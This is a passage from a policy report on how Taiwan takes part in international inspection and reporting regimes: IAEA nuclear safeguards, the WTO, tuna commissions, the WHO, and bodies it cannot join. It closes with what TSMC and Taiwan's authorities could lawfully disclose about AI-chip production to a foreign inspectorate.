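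Section 33 also keeps the trilateral agreement in force only while the United States has a cooperation agreement with Taiwan, either the 1955 agreement or "a new superseding agreement". A 1972 agreement replaced the 1955 one, and the trilateral agreement continued under it. When the 1972 agreement was about to expire, Washington and Taipei had to replace it, or inspections would have lost most of their legal basis without anyone giving notice.

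### From American supplies to everything nuclear

As written in 1971, the trilateral agreement covered only what the United States supplied and what came into contact with it. A reactor bought elsewhere could have fallen outside it. The Canadian research reactor did, so the IAEA inspected it under a separate 1969 agreement. Taiwan also had not concluded the wider safeguards agreement that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires, which would have covered all of its nuclear material.

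The United States filled much of the gap by treating other countries' exports as its own. The White House described the method in papers it sent to Congress in January 2014, including a State Department assessment. Other suppliers had to ensure that safeguards would apply to their exports, but they could not make agreements with Taiwan, so only the United States could trade with it directly. More than thirty years before those papers, the United States decided not to use this position to create a monopoly. It arranged with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom to report their supplies to the IAEA as American, whether or not the goods entered the United States.

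This fiction suited everyone. Foreign companies got a market, Taiwan got a choice of suppliers, and inspectors could see goods that the trilateral agreement did not strictly cover. The American government could tell other exporters that the IAEA was safeguarding every nuclear facility in Taiwan. But this was only a practice, and according to the State Department, Taiwan had no apparent legal obligation to accept safeguards on everything, apart from its own view of its duties under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In theory, it could have refused to add a new, home-made item to the inventory.

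A second limitation was that inspectors checked listed items and had little means of finding anything unlisted. After the IAEA failed to detect Iraq's undeclared work, its Board approved the additional protocol in 1997, which gives inspectors wider access to information and places. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* says that without the protocol's measures, the agency cannot credibly assure anyone that a country has no undeclared nuclear material.

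Taiwan could not adopt its own protocol because it could not conclude a new treaty with the IAEA. On 25 March 1998 the agency's deputy director general for safeguards wrote to the chairman of Taiwan's Atomic Energy Council, as the regulator was then called, and proposed applying the protocol's measures there. The chairman accepted in a letter of 26 June. According to the White House papers, Taiwan's nuclear power programme was the first to which the IAEA applied the measures. The Nuclear Safety Commission says only that Taiwan agreed to them much earlier than most IAEA members.

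Technical officials exchanged the letters over about three months. They agreed to "implementation of the measures" rather than to the protocol itself, so neither side had to decide whether Taiwan was a state. Beijing had a seat on the Board by then, but if it objected, it did not stop the measures from taking effect. A letter is easier to disown than a treaty, however, and for the next fifteen years Taiwan's acceptance of the wider inspections rested on little more than these letters and Taipei's wish to be trusted.

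### The agreement of 2013

AIT and TECRO signed their nuclear cooperation agreement in Washington on 20 December 2013, and it took effect in 2014. American law requires such an agreement for significant nuclear exports. According to the State Department's assessment, one purpose was to make safeguards on everything a legal duty, where before they had been only a practice.

Article 10 makes cooperation depend on IAEA safeguards over all nuclear activities in "the territory of the authorities represented by TECRO". This wording allows the agreement to bind Taiwan's government and describe the land it governs without naming a country. Applying the 1971 agreement to all of those activities satisfies the requirement. Article 10 also calls for the additional protocol's measures, so a binding agreement now backs the commitment in the 1998 letters.

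An Agreed Minute, which is part of the agreement, extends the old fiction about American supplies to all nuclear material and equipment in Taiwan when the agreement took effect. All of it came under the agreement as though it had been transferred from the United States. Nobody may make or import more without the prior written consent of both parties. TECRO would hardly block its own side's plans, so the United States in effect has a veto. The State Department's assessment quotes a version of the clause that requires consent from AIT alone. The Minute also bars either side from using the agreement to gain an unfair commercial advantage.

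The IAEA is not a party to the 2013 agreement, so AIT and TECRO had to plan for the possibility that it would stop inspecting. Article 10 obliges them to consult and immediately arrange a replacement if either learns that the agency is not applying safeguards, or will not be, "for any reason". The replacement may involve the IAEA in some other form or only the two parties, but it must follow IAEA principles and give equivalent assurance.

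The Agreed Minute gives AIT inspection rights of its own until AIT and TECRO agree that a replacement is working. AIT may review the design of reactors and other facilities, require Taiwan to keep records and produce reports, and send in inspectors, who may install devices and take independent measurements. The inspectors would have access to "all places and data necessary" to account for the material. They must be acceptable to TECRO, which cannot unreasonably refuse them. American agencies, such as the Department of Energy, would do the work on AIT's behalf.

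The 2013 fallback is more demanding than the one in the 1971 agreement, which revived old American rights item by item after a decision by the Board. The newer fallback takes effect once either party knows that inspections have stopped, without a Board decision. If Beijing persuaded the IAEA to leave Taiwan, American inspectors could take over, which would strengthen the American presence on the island. Beijing therefore has less to gain from pushing the IAEA out, although there is no statement in the agreement or the State Department's assessment that Washington designed the clause as a deterrent.

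The fallback would still give everyone else less assurance. Japan or South Korea might well trust American inspectors in Taiwan, but it is hard to imagine Beijing doing so.

Article 15(2) keeps the trilateral agreement in force by declaring the 2013 agreement to be the "new superseding agreement" that the 1971 text allows for. Because the 2013 agreement has no expiry date, the trilateral one no longer has one either. But the clause records only that "the Parties", AIT and TECRO, read the 1971 text this way. Neither institution existed in 1971, and the IAEA, which was a party to the trilateral agreement, did not sign the extension. The extension has held because the IAEA has continued its inspections.

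The agreement also lets Washington see more than the public does. Under the Agreed Minute, the IAEA "shall be authorized" to tell AIT how it is applying safeguards in Taiwan if AIT asks. This means Taipei can't object, but the wording can't oblige the IAEA to answer. AIT can also ask TECRO directly for a report on the inventories.

If Taiwan materially violates the safeguards terms, the United States can stop cooperating and demand the return, at fair market value, of what it supplied and any plutonium made from it. The United States must first consider whether the breach was deliberate and, if it was not, try to allow Taiwan time to repair it. Article 7 forbids Taiwan, but not the United States, to possess plants for enriching uranium or for reprocessing (extracting plutonium from spent fuel). The agreement does not provide for arbitration, so the two sides must negotiate any dispute, which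 favours the side that supplies the fuel.

### How the IAEA publishes its findings on Taiwan

Every year the IAEA's secretariat publishes a Safeguards Statement, which gives its conclusions for each group of states. In the statement for 2023, the IAEA reported applying safeguards for 189 states. A footnote to that number reads "And Taiwan, China," and another gives the IAEA's usual disclaimer about legal status.

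The same footnote is attached to a more important number, the 74 states for which the secretariat gave its strongest conclusion. It found no sign of diverted declared material or of undeclared material or activities in these states, and concluded that all of their nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For another 62 states, including Mexico and Thailand, it could vouch only for declared material, because it had not finished evaluating whether they had undeclared material or activities. Taiwan is in the stronger group, although the report's list of the 74 does not name it.

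The IAEA says it draws its strongest conclusion only where a state has a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force. Taiwan has neither, yet the agency draws that conclusion for it. Taiwan's trilateral agreement follows the older safeguards rules. Three states, including India, still have agreements under those rules, and for them the IAEA vouches only for the particular items under safeguards. It presumably treats Taiwan differently because inspections there now cover everything and include the protocol's measures.

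A practical benefit of the strongest conclusion is that the IAEA can then move to integrated safeguards, a combination of measures that lets it adjust how often and how intensively it checks declared sites. It was applying these in 70 states in 2023, with Taiwan again added in the footnote.

The IAEA still attached the same three words to its count of states with safeguards agreements as of 30 June 2025. By June 2026, when its Board discussed the safeguards report for 2025, the group with the strongest conclusion had grown to 75 states, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*.

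Taipei benefits because other governments can read an independent judgement of its nuclear programme in the same document as everyone else's, but each favourable result appears under a name that describes Taiwan as part of China.

### What is left to inspect

In 2013 Taiwan had six working power reactors, at the Chinshan, Kuosheng and Maanshan plants. All six have since closed, the last one at Maanshan in May 2025. A fourth plant, at Lungmen, never opened. In August 2025 a referendum on restarting Maanshan won a majority but got too few votes to pass. Taipower, the state-owned utility, has since studied a restart.

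Inspections continue after a reactor closes because, under the trilateral agreement, a facility stays on the inventory while it contains listed material, which includes spent fuel. According to the White House papers, the storage pools at Chinshan and Kuosheng were running out of room, Taipower was building dry storage beside the reactors, and Taiwan did not expect to open a permanent underground repository before 2055. Unless Taiwan sends the spent fuel abroad, inspectors will therefore have to account for it at the closed plants for decades. Restarting a reactor would give them new shipments and new plutonium to count, but it would not require a new safeguards agreement.

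In 2013 the inventory covered power plants as well as the small research reactor at National Tsing Hua University, which had been running since 1961, and a laboratory at the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research (INER) that examined used reactor fuel.

### The weapons programme that ended in 1988

INER is also where Taiwan's government tried, from the late 1960s, to acquire the means of making a nuclear weapon. The State Department's assessment mentions this only briefly, as "concerns" in the 1970s and 1980s over the direction of the nuclear programme, but it also lists the capabilities INER has since shut down. These included recovering and converting uranium, making reactor fuel, running three research reactors, reprocessing spent fuel on a small scale and handling plutonium. Each could have had a civilian purpose, but together they covered most of the steps from raw uranium to separated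 plutonium, and there was no commercial need for them there.

The largest reactor came from Canada and was the same general type as the one that made the plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test.

Inspectors kept records of the reactor's fuel, and by most accounts they found irregularities at INER in the mid-1970s that added to American suspicions. It is hard to say how much their findings mattered on their own, because American intelligence was also watching the institute. The Board never found Taiwan in breach of its safeguards obligations, but Washington confronted Taipei, and in 1976 Taiwan's government promised the Americans that it would give up reprocessing.

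That promise was broken in the 1980s, when work that could lead to a weapon resumed while the IAEA was still inspecting. The best evidence of it came from Chang Hsien-yi, INER's deputy director, who was informing for the CIA. In January 1988 the CIA moved him and his family to the United States. President Chiang Ching-kuo died the same month, and American officials demanded that his successor, Lee Teng-hui, close the Canadian reactor and end the sensitive work. Lee agreed, and the reactor shut down permanently that year.

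Some of what the inspectors missed lay outside their job. The safeguards agreements of the time applied to listed items, and the inventory included a building only if it contained such items. Taiwan could plan a weapon, train people and build an empty laboratory without having to list anything. Inspectors could reasonably hope to notice missing fuel, but an official like Chang knew what the fuel was for before any went missing.

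The inspections probably slowed the programme. A government that wanted plutonium from the Canadian reactor had to take it from fuel that inspectors were counting or irradiate fuel they didn't know about, and both were riskier than using an unwatched reactor. Nobody can say how much difference the inspections made, because American pressure was slowing the programme at the same time.

Two later changes address what went wrong. The additional protocol's measures let inspectors ask about places and activities not listed on the inventory. Article 7 of the 2013 agreement bans reprocessing plants, so the United States can now call such a plant a violation without first showing that plutonium is missing. Had both been in place in the 1980s, the IAEA would have had a better chance of finding the work at INER, and Washington would have had a written prohibition to cite.

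Neither would have replaced Chang or the American willingness to act on what he reported. In 1988 Taiwan depended on the United States for arms and nuclear fuel, so Lee had strong reasons to comply, and Washington wanted the programme closed. If Washington had chosen to ignore the programme, the inspectors would have had only the evidence they could gather themselves, which had not been enough to stop the work in the 1980s.

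## How other international bodies take information from Taiwan

Taiwan's government sends trade notices to the World Trade Organization (WTO), catch figures to fisheries commissions, and disease alerts to the World Health Organization (WHO). It has no direct channel to the chemical weapons inspectorate, to Interpol, or to the UN committee that monitors national controls on weapons materials. Arrangements differ in the capacity in which Taiwan acts, who signs for it, who transmits the data, what Taiwan receives in return, and whether Beijing had to consent. Taiwan's position has been most secure where Beijing had to consent only once.

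### The WTO: full membership for a customs territory

Taiwan has been a full member of the WTO since 1 January 2002. Article XII of the organisation's founding agreement opens membership to states and to any separate customs territory "possessing full autonomy in the conduct of its external commercial relations". Taiwan runs its own customs and sets its own trade policy, so the other members could admit it without deciding whether it is a country. Hong Kong and Macau, which belong to China, are also WTO members in their own right, so membership as a customs territory does not imply statehood.

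Taiwan is a member of the WTO under the name "the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu", which lists the islands that Taipei governs. WTO documents usually shorten this to "Chinese Taipei". Taiwan's own officials sign for it, and its mission in Geneva files its notifications on subsidies, product standards and import licences, as other members' missions do, without any other government forwarding or approving them. Every few years the WTO's staff review Taiwan's trade policy, and the other members, including China, can question its officials.

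In return, Taiwan receives everything other members receive, including their notifications, a vote, and the right to bring disputes. In 2008 it joined the United States and Japan in challenging European Union tariffs on certain electronics, and in 2010 a WTO panel ruled largely in their favor.

Beijing influenced when Taiwan joined the WTO, but the rules gave it no veto. In 1992, when the WTO's predecessor agreed to consider Taipei's application, the chairman of its council recorded an understanding that members would admit China first. China joined on 11 December 2001, three weeks before Taiwan. Taiwan was admitted even though relations with Beijing were poor. Its president, Chen Shui-bian, belonged to the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which leans towards independence, and official contact across the strait had almost stopped, according to Herington and Lee (2014), in *The limits of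 global health diplomacy*. Taiwan has never had to renew its WTO membership.

### Fisheries: the "fishing entity"

Tuna move between national waters and the high seas, so governments set catch limits jointly through regional commissions. Taiwan has one of the world's largest long-distance fishing fleets. Limits that left out its boats would do little to protect tuna, but Taiwan could not sign fisheries conventions as a state. Negotiators got around this by using the term "fishing entity". The UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995 extends its rules to fishing entities with boats on the high seas, and in practice the term means Taiwan.

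At a conference in Honolulu in September 2000, governments adopted the convention that created the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC). Taiwan is not on the convention's list of governments entitled to sign. A separate short document, WCPFC's *Arrangement for the Participation of Fishing Entities* (2000), provides for its participation instead. In it, the conference invites "Chinese Taipei, as a fishing entity" to take part, and Chinese Taipei declares its intention to accept the rules. The only signature lines are for Chinese Taipei and the conference chairman, so no government had to sign next to Taipei.

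The declaration of intent did not bind Taiwan. Under Annex I of WCPFC's *Convention on the Conservation and Management of Highly Migratory Fish Stocks*, a fishing entity whose boats catch these fish in the convention area can deliver a written instrument to New Zealand, which keeps the treaty papers. The convention binds the entity thirty days later. The existing parties do not vote on whether to accept it, whereas a state that was not on the original list can join only if they agree by consensus to invite it.

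From then on, the convention's references to members of the Commission also cover the fishing entity. Taiwan must supply catch and biological data every year and send the Commission details of every vessel it authorises. If another member alleges a violation and provides the relevant information, Taiwan must investigate and report back within two months. On the high seas, its boats must carry satellite transmitters that give their position in near real time, and the Commission can receive this data directly. The boats must also accept boarding by authorised inspectors and, if the Commission requires it, independent observers who record the catch, so outside records could show if Taiwan under-reported it.

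In return, Taiwan receives the other members' vessel records and takes part in decisions, including those on catch limits. A few roles are reserved for states, as the chairman must come from one of the contracting parties, which also choose the headquarters and appoint the executive director. If a dispute involves a fishing entity and talks fail, either side can take it to binding arbitration under the rules of the Permanent Court of Arbitration. This is a more practical remedy for Taiwan than the arbitration clause in its nuclear safeguards agreement. Annex I also provides that its terms on participation are "solely for the purposes of this Convention", which makes them hard to cite as recognition of Taiwan elsewhere.

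China was one of the states entitled to sign, so it had its chance to object to Annex I while governments were negotiating the text. Members can now revise the annex only by consensus, meaning that nobody formally objects, so Beijing can veto any expansion of Taiwan's role. But Taiwan also takes part in decisions, so on a plain reading it could block its own removal.

Taiwan has since used the same approach elsewhere. In February 2013 its representative in South Korea signed the instrument for the North Pacific Fisheries Commission at the foreign ministry in Seoul, and the agreement then went to Taiwan's legislature for approval, according to the Taipei Times (2013). The text published by the South Pacific fisheries body, SPRFMO (2023), shows that China and the "Chinese Taipei Fishing Entity" both signed the final act of the negotiations for a South Pacific convention.

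These commissions can also punish Taiwan. In 2005 the Atlantic tuna commission sharply cut Taiwan's bigeye tuna quota for the following year because Taiwan's fleet had broken the commission's rules.

The Indian Ocean tuna commission is part of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and has no membership category for a fishing entity, so Taiwan cannot join as one. Taiwan's delegates attend as invited experts and cannot vote on catch limits, although Taiwan's boats are among the most important in that ocean. The commission needs Taiwan's data as much as the Pacific tuna commission does, so the two treat Taiwan differently because of the Indian Ocean commission's place in the UN system.

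### The WHO's agreement with Beijing

The WHO is a UN agency, and in 1972 its assembly recognised the People's Republic as China's only representative. When severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) reached Taiwan in 2003, Taipei tried to notify the WHO directly. Herington and Lee found that the lack of formal relations between Taiwan and the WHO delayed official notifications and blocked some direct technical help. Health officials in Taiwan later told them that WHO expertise would have been useful but wasn't essential.

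On 14 May 2005 China's health ministry and the WHO's secretariat signed a memorandum of understanding about contact with Taiwan. Taiwan did not sign it, and Beijing had not told Taipei beforehand, according to China Daily's *Beijing okays technical cooperation between WHO and Taiwan* (2005). The Chinese health minister, Gao Qiang, called it "a big gift to our Taiwan compatriots".

The WHO has not published the memorandum. A spokesman for the Kuomintang (KMT), then Taiwan's main opposition party, said he had obtained its terms through Beijing's offices for Taiwan affairs. By his account, the WHO could invite Taiwanese experts individually to technical activities, send staff to Taiwan to study disease, and send help in a serious outbreak (Taipei Times, 2005). Herington and Lee, who had a document on how the WHO would apply the memorandum, describe tighter conditions. Taiwanese officials could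 attend only in a personal capacity and with prior approval from Beijing's health ministry, and the WHO agreed not to invite anyone of director-general rank or above. Between 2005 and 2008, Taiwanese representatives attended 21 of about 1,000 technical meetings.

The United States wanted the arrangement to survive. According to an American cable published by WikiLeaks (2005), AIT's deputy director learned that Taipei might release the memorandum if it contained objectionable wording. He warned the foreign ministry that publication could wreck an agreement, negotiated over months, on Taiwan's part in the WHO's health regulations. He urged Taipei not to let the term "Taiwan, China" in a confidential document ruin the opportunity. This advice was consistent with Washington's support for the same name in its 1983 bargain over nuclear inspections.

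The revised International Health Regulations, the WHO's binding rules on reporting outbreaks, took effect in June 2007. Each country names a "national focal point" that exchanges alerts with the WHO. Taiwan and its allies had won a clause on "universal application", which they hoped would give Taiwan its own focal point. Beijing used the same idea to claim that China's focal point covered Taiwan. Its ambassador in Geneva, Li Baodong, set out this position in a letter of 16 January 2008, published in WHO's *Application du Règlement sanitaire international (2005)* (2008). China's focal point would handle routine matters through existing health contacts across the strait, and emergencies would fall under the 2005 memorandum. Li said this was working smoothly, without any gap.

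A year later, the WHO opened a direct channel. Taiwan's voters had elected Ma Ying-jeou of the KMT, who wanted better relations with Beijing. *WHO agrees to include Taiwan in the implementation of IHR* (2009), from Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control, lists five proposals that a WHO official, Bernard Kean, sent to the agency's director in January 2009. The WHO would accept a contact point in Taiwan and communicate with it directly. It would provide a password to its secure website for information on outbreaks. If Taiwan had a health emergency of international concern, the WHO would send experts there and invite Taiwan's representatives to the emergency committee. Taiwan could also propose an expert for the WHO's roster.

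These terms were useful because, for the first time, information would go in both directions without passing through Beijing. But they still depended on Beijing's permission, as an internal WHO memo of 14 September 2010 revealed. A Taiwanese legislator leaked the memo in May 2011, and the WHO confirmed that it was genuine, according to the Taipei Times (2011). The memo described an arrangement, communicated to the WHO's Director-General by China's mission in Geneva, that "allows certain interactions and communications" with health authorities in Taipei. WHO staff had to list information about Taiwan under China. Their technical units could write to Taiwan's contact point only through the WHO's own contact point, according to another report in the Taipei Times (2011).

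Each set of papers used a different name for the same office in Taipei. A Taiwanese official called it a "National IHR Focal Point", the term used for a state's office (Ho, in *Participant's Respective National IHR Focal Point*). Kean's letter of 2009 used "Point of Contact in Taipei", according to a protest letter from Taiwan's health minister printed in the Taipei Times (2011). The 2010 memo used "point of contact of Taiwan Province". These differences were workable while the WHO's instructions stayed private. After the leak, the opposition called for a boycott of that month's World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the WHO's members. The government protested but said its delegation would still attend.

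### Observer status and its loss

Taiwan attended the World Health Assembly as an observer. The WHO's secretariat sent the first invitation by fax on 28 April 2009, addressed to "the Department of Health, Chinese Taipei". Taiwan's delegates could speak and lobby but not vote. The WHO's constitution gives observers no legal standing, and the Director-General had to invite Taiwan again each year.

Observer status did not guarantee access to technical work. In 2011 Taiwan asked to join 21 working panels and other activities. The WHO approved eight requests, rejected nine and did not answer four, according to Herington and Lee.

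The World Medical Association's *WMA Council Resolution on Observer Status for Taiwan* records that the invitations continued until 2016 and then stopped. The DPP had returned to power in May 2016 under Tsai Ing-wen, who did not accept the formula behind Beijing's dealings with the KMT, that there is one China but each side may interpret what that means. The WHO's need for disease information from Taiwan had not changed, so the most likely explanation is that Beijing withdrew its consent and the Director-General stopped inviting Taiwan as a result.

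Taiwan's contact point was still sending emails in December 2019, after the observer seat had ended. However, the World Medical Association complains that the WHO's portal for the health regulations doesn't list the contact point's details. Other countries' focal points therefore cannot look up Taiwan's details the way they look up each other's.

### The email of 31 December 2019

On 31 December 2019, Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control emailed the WHO about news reports of "at least seven atypical pneumonia cases" in Wuhan. It added that the local authorities did not believe the illness was SARS, that tests were continuing, and that "cases have been isolated for treatment". It asked the WHO for any relevant information. The Hindu reported that the health minister, Chen Shih-chung, read the email aloud in April 2020, after Taiwan and the United States had accused the WHO of ignoring a warning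 that the disease could spread between people.

The WHO replied that the email contained "no mention" of human-to-human transmission, according to the Taipei Times (2020). Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare answered that specialists would have understood this was implied, because "atypical pneumonia" in China commonly means SARS, which spreads between people, and the email had deliberately mentioned isolation.

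The WHO is right that the email does not contain the warning Taiwan's government later described. A specialist could have inferred it from the isolation of patients, but hospitals may isolate patients as a precaution, and the email also passed on the Wuhan authorities' belief that the illness was not SARS. The email was mainly a request for information. Still, an agency that receives such a request from a place that suffered badly from SARS has good reason to ask what prompted it.

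Taiwan had also asked the Chinese side. A Chinese agency answered that evening, according to a page from Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare (2019). The agency said that experts had gone to Wuhan, and it passed on the city health commission's announcement of 27 cases, seven of them serious, with no obvious spread between people. Much of the reply therefore repeated a public announcement that was too reassuring.

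The five measures of 2009, as Taiwan's agency summarised them, covered who could contact whom, but not what an alert from Taiwan had to contain or how the WHO should respond. Each side could therefore describe the email later in the way that suited it, which made the dispute harder to settle.

### Bodies with no direct channel

Kassenova (2011), in *A Black Hole in the Global Nonproliferation Regime*, argued that Taiwan is effectively a legal and political gap in cooperation against the spread of weapons. Taiwan supplies large amounts of high technology with possible military uses, but cannot join nonproliferation treaties and has only limited access to other governments' information.

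Taiwan cannot join the Chemical Weapons Convention, and this exclusion can directly restrict its access to chemicals. The convention's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), checks declarations from member states. The convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules. Members may not transfer Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents, to non-members. Since April 2000 they have also had to refuse non-members Schedule 2 chemicals, some of which have industrial uses. To transfer Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry uses in large quantities, they must obtain an end-use certificate from the non-member.

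These limits encourage reluctant governments to join, but Taiwan cannot join. The limits apply to Taiwanese companies if the exporting government treats Taiwan as a non-member, but arguably not if it accepts that Taiwan is part of China, which is a member. China, however, cannot declare chemical plants it does not control or open them to inspectors. Under either reading, the OPCW gets no declaration from the authorities who run the island.

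Taiwan has not been a member of Interpol since China joined in 1984. Kassenova (2012), in *Global Non-Proliferation and the Taiwan Dilemma*, noted that Taiwan's police cannot use I-24/7, the network through which Interpol's members exchange information on suspects in real time. They depend on friendly police forces to pass on notices, and Taiwanese officials complain that these often arrive late or incomplete. Those officials are campaigning for observer status, so they have reason to stress the problem, but a second-hand notice can hardly be faster than a direct one. Information from Taiwan also has to go through friendly police forces to reach Interpol.

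Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the materials for them, from terrorists and other non-state groups. A Council committee collects national reports on how states do this. Kassenova describes Taiwan as technically outside the resolution's reach. Taiwan also belongs to none of the four main export-control groups, but its government has copied their control lists into its own rules.

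Taiwan's voluntary compliance has been only partly recognised. In an index of nuclear materials security that Kassenova cited in 2012, Taiwan scored 100 out of 100 for its domestic legislation and for its safeguards record, but only 55 overall. It lost marks on implementing Resolution 1540 and on other international legal commitments, in both cases largely because of its status. Relying on voluntary compliance was also a problem for other countries. In 2006 and 2007 a Taiwanese trading company made 14 deals to supply North Korea with computers that turned out to be for its missile and nuclear programmes. Taiwan's government could prosecute such a company under its own law, but other governments could not hold Taipei to a treaty obligation.

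### What makes a channel last

| Body | Taiwan's capacity | Who signs for Taiwan | Who transmits the data | What Taiwan receives | Beijing's consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTO | Full member, as a separate customs territory | Its own officials | Its mission in Geneva | All that members receive, including a vote | No formal veto, but China had to join first |
| WCPFC | Fishing entity | Its own representative | Taiwan's government, plus transmitters on its boats | Vessel records and a part in decisions | At the drafting stage |
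| WHO contact point, since 2009 | Technical contact | Nobody; the WHO relies on an arrangement with Beijing | Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control | Access to outbreak alerts and some expert help | Yes |
| World Health Assembly, 2009–2016 | Observer | Nobody; the Director-General invites it | Its delegation, in meetings | The right to speak | Yes, in practice every year |
| OPCW | None | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing | Taiwan cannot join while the OPCW accepts China as covering it |
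| Interpol | None since 1984 | Nobody | Friendly police forces | Notices, second-hand | Not needed for informal help |
| Resolution 1540 committee | None | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing | No procedure exists for Taiwan to report |

Taiwan has kept its channels to the WTO and the Pacific fisheries commission through long periods when Beijing refused to deal with Taiwan's government. Beijing's consent mattered at the start in both bodies, but Taiwan then had rights under a published text that Beijing could not cancel alone. Taiwan lost its place at the World Health Assembly after one change of president, because it needed a new invitation every spring and Beijing could try to block each one.

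A rival explanation is whether the body belongs to the UN system, since the WTO and the WCPFC are outside it and the WHO is inside. The contrast between the Pacific and Indian Ocean tuna commissions suggests that this matters a great deal. But it can't explain everything, because the WHO's contact point continued after Taiwan lost its observer seat, and the IAEA still inspects Taiwan. It seems harder for a UN body to give Taiwan a formal role than to leave a technical one in place.

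The contact point may have survived because it was less visible than the observer seat and more useful. A minister addressing the assembly under the name "Chinese Taipei" was news in Taiwan every year, and the KMT presented it as a diplomatic success. An email address at a disease-control agency carries little prestige, and Beijing would have had to explain why it wanted the address closed. This explanation is a guess based on only one comparison, but it fits Beijing's toleration of nuclear inspections.

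Other countries' need for Taiwan's information was not enough to secure a channel for it. They needed its disease reports during SARS at least as much as they needed its tuna figures. But the fisheries commissions had made reporting a duty for Taiwan, with inspectors to check it and penalties for violations. If they removed Taiwan, they would free one of the largest fleets in the Pacific from their catch limits. The WHO, by contrast, could stop inviting Taiwan to its assembly without releasing it from any obligation.

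## What TSMC and Taiwan's government hold and may lawfully disclose

TSMC knows how many accelerators leave its packaging lines, but it can be wrong about who ends up with its chips. In 2024 a Canadian firm found a TSMC-made die inside a Huawei accelerator, four years after TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei. Taiwan's customs and trade officials hold records of what leaves the island. Taiwan appears to have no statute written to let TSMC or these officials report to a foreign inspectorate. But its trade-secrets law does not stop TSMC from disclosing its own figures, and TSMC could disclose its customers' figures with their consent.

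### The records and who holds them

| Record | Holder | What an inspectorate could learn | Commercial sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts | TSMC | How much silicon enters production on each process | High for one customer or process; low for the company as a whole |
| Yields | TSMC | What share of the dies on those wafers work | Very high, because they reveal costs and technical progress |
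| Packaging output | TSMC | Close to a count of the accelerators TSMC finishes | High by customer; moderate as a total |
| Customer orders | TSMC | Who is buying which design, and how many they want next | Very high, because they reveal product plans |
| Customer checks | TSMC | Whom TSMC believed it was supplying, and for what use | High for the customer |
| Export declarations | Customs | The exporter, consignee, contents, quantity, value and destination of a shipment | High for one shipment; low as statistics |
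| Export permits | Trade authorities | Which controlled goods the government let out, and to whom | High |
| End-use statements | Trade authorities | What a buyer promised to do with the goods | Moderate to high |

Wafer starts give only a rough count of working chips unless inspectors also know the yield. If 10,000 wafers carry 60 large dies each, a yield of 70% rather than 60% means 60,000 more working dies. TSMC guards its yields closely because a rival could use them to work out TSMC's costs. Inspectors could count finished packages without knowing the yield, but they would still have to rely on TSMC's figure for how many it scrapped. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes inspecting chip plants to establish how many chips they make. Inspectors could look at yields during such a visit without taking copies away.

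Much of the data's sensitivity comes from naming the customer. TSMC already publishes its revenue every month and its total wafer shipments every quarter. Competitors would learn more from a quarterly total of accelerator packages than from those figures, but much less than from a table showing how many went to Nvidia and how many to AMD.

Customs records are useful mainly for checking other parties' figures. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for a surge in a region's accelerator imports beyond what its declared data centres need. Taiwan's export declarations would show the same shipments from the exporting side. Customs data alone could not produce a reliable count, because tariff codes group accelerators with other processors, and an accelerator that a Taiwanese company installs in a server leaves the island as part of a computer.

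An end-use statement is a promise that needs checking. Wasil and colleagues point to the US State Department's Blue Lantern programme for arms exports, in which officials check a sale before licensing it, before shipment and after delivery. An inspectorate would learn from Taiwan's files where to make the checks after delivery.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, go further and propose a global chip registry, with checks on buyers and a documented chain of custody. Taiwan could provide the first entry for most accelerators, and companies later in the supply chain would have to provide the rest.

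### Contracts and trade secrets

TSMC promises its customers confidentiality. In 2021 Kung Ming-hsin, a government minister who also sat on TSMC's board, told legislators that confidentiality agreements barred the company from disclosing sensitive details, according to the Taipei Times. The agreements are private, but contracts of this kind usually let a company disclose what the law compels it to. If TSMC's do, it would need each customer's consent to answer a voluntary request but not to meet a legal duty to report.

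Asking TSMC's customers for consent might not be so hard. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon take most of its CoWoS output, so four consents would cover most accelerators. But a customer secretly buying for somebody else would have the most reason to refuse, and would probably be one of the smaller ones.

The *Trade Secrets Act* (Ministry of Economic Affairs, 2020, official English text) broadly defines a trade secret as information used in production, sales or operations that people in the field don't generally know, that has value because it is secret, and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect. TSMC's packaging output very likely qualifies. The Act protects owners against other people, so it doesn't prevent TSMC from disclosing this information itself.

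Information that belongs to a customer, such as a chip design or perhaps the size of an order, is difficult to disclose lawfully. Under Article 10 of the Trade Secrets Act, someone who lawfully holds a secret misappropriates it by disclosing it in breach of a duty of secrecy. A breach of contract can therefore also violate the Act, and if the violation is intentional, a court may award up to three times the proven damages.

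Criminal liability also requires that the offender intend an illicit gain or a loss to the secret's holder. A TSMC manager who sent totals to an inspectorate to help verify a treaty would hardly have such intent. The maximum sentence is five years, but if the purpose is to use the secret abroad or in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau, the sentence is one to ten years. Prosecutors need a complaint to pursue the basic offence, but not the offence involving use abroad.

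Article 9 separately forbids government employees to disclose trade secrets learned on duty "without due cause", and the Act raises the criminal penalties by up to half for civil servants. It does not define due cause. An agreement with an inspectorate might qualify, but few officials would want to be the first to risk prosecution by relying on one.

Customs officers have a clearer legal route to disclosure. Article 12 of Taiwan's Customs Act requires them to keep declarations secret, but one of its exceptions covers agencies or persons that the Ministry of Finance approves. The ministry could try to approve an inspectorate this way, although the drafters were probably thinking of Taiwanese agencies. The article also lets customs give other government agencies statistics that don't name the companies.

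According to 章 (2023), *保護？還是管制？* ("Protection or control?"), Taiwan's government promised the original Trade Secrets Act of 1996 under threat of US trade retaliation. The Act contained no criminal penalties at first, partly for fear of the shock to local industry. In 2021, Taiwanese politicians cited it in opposing a US request for data.

### Core key technologies and the 2-nanometre case

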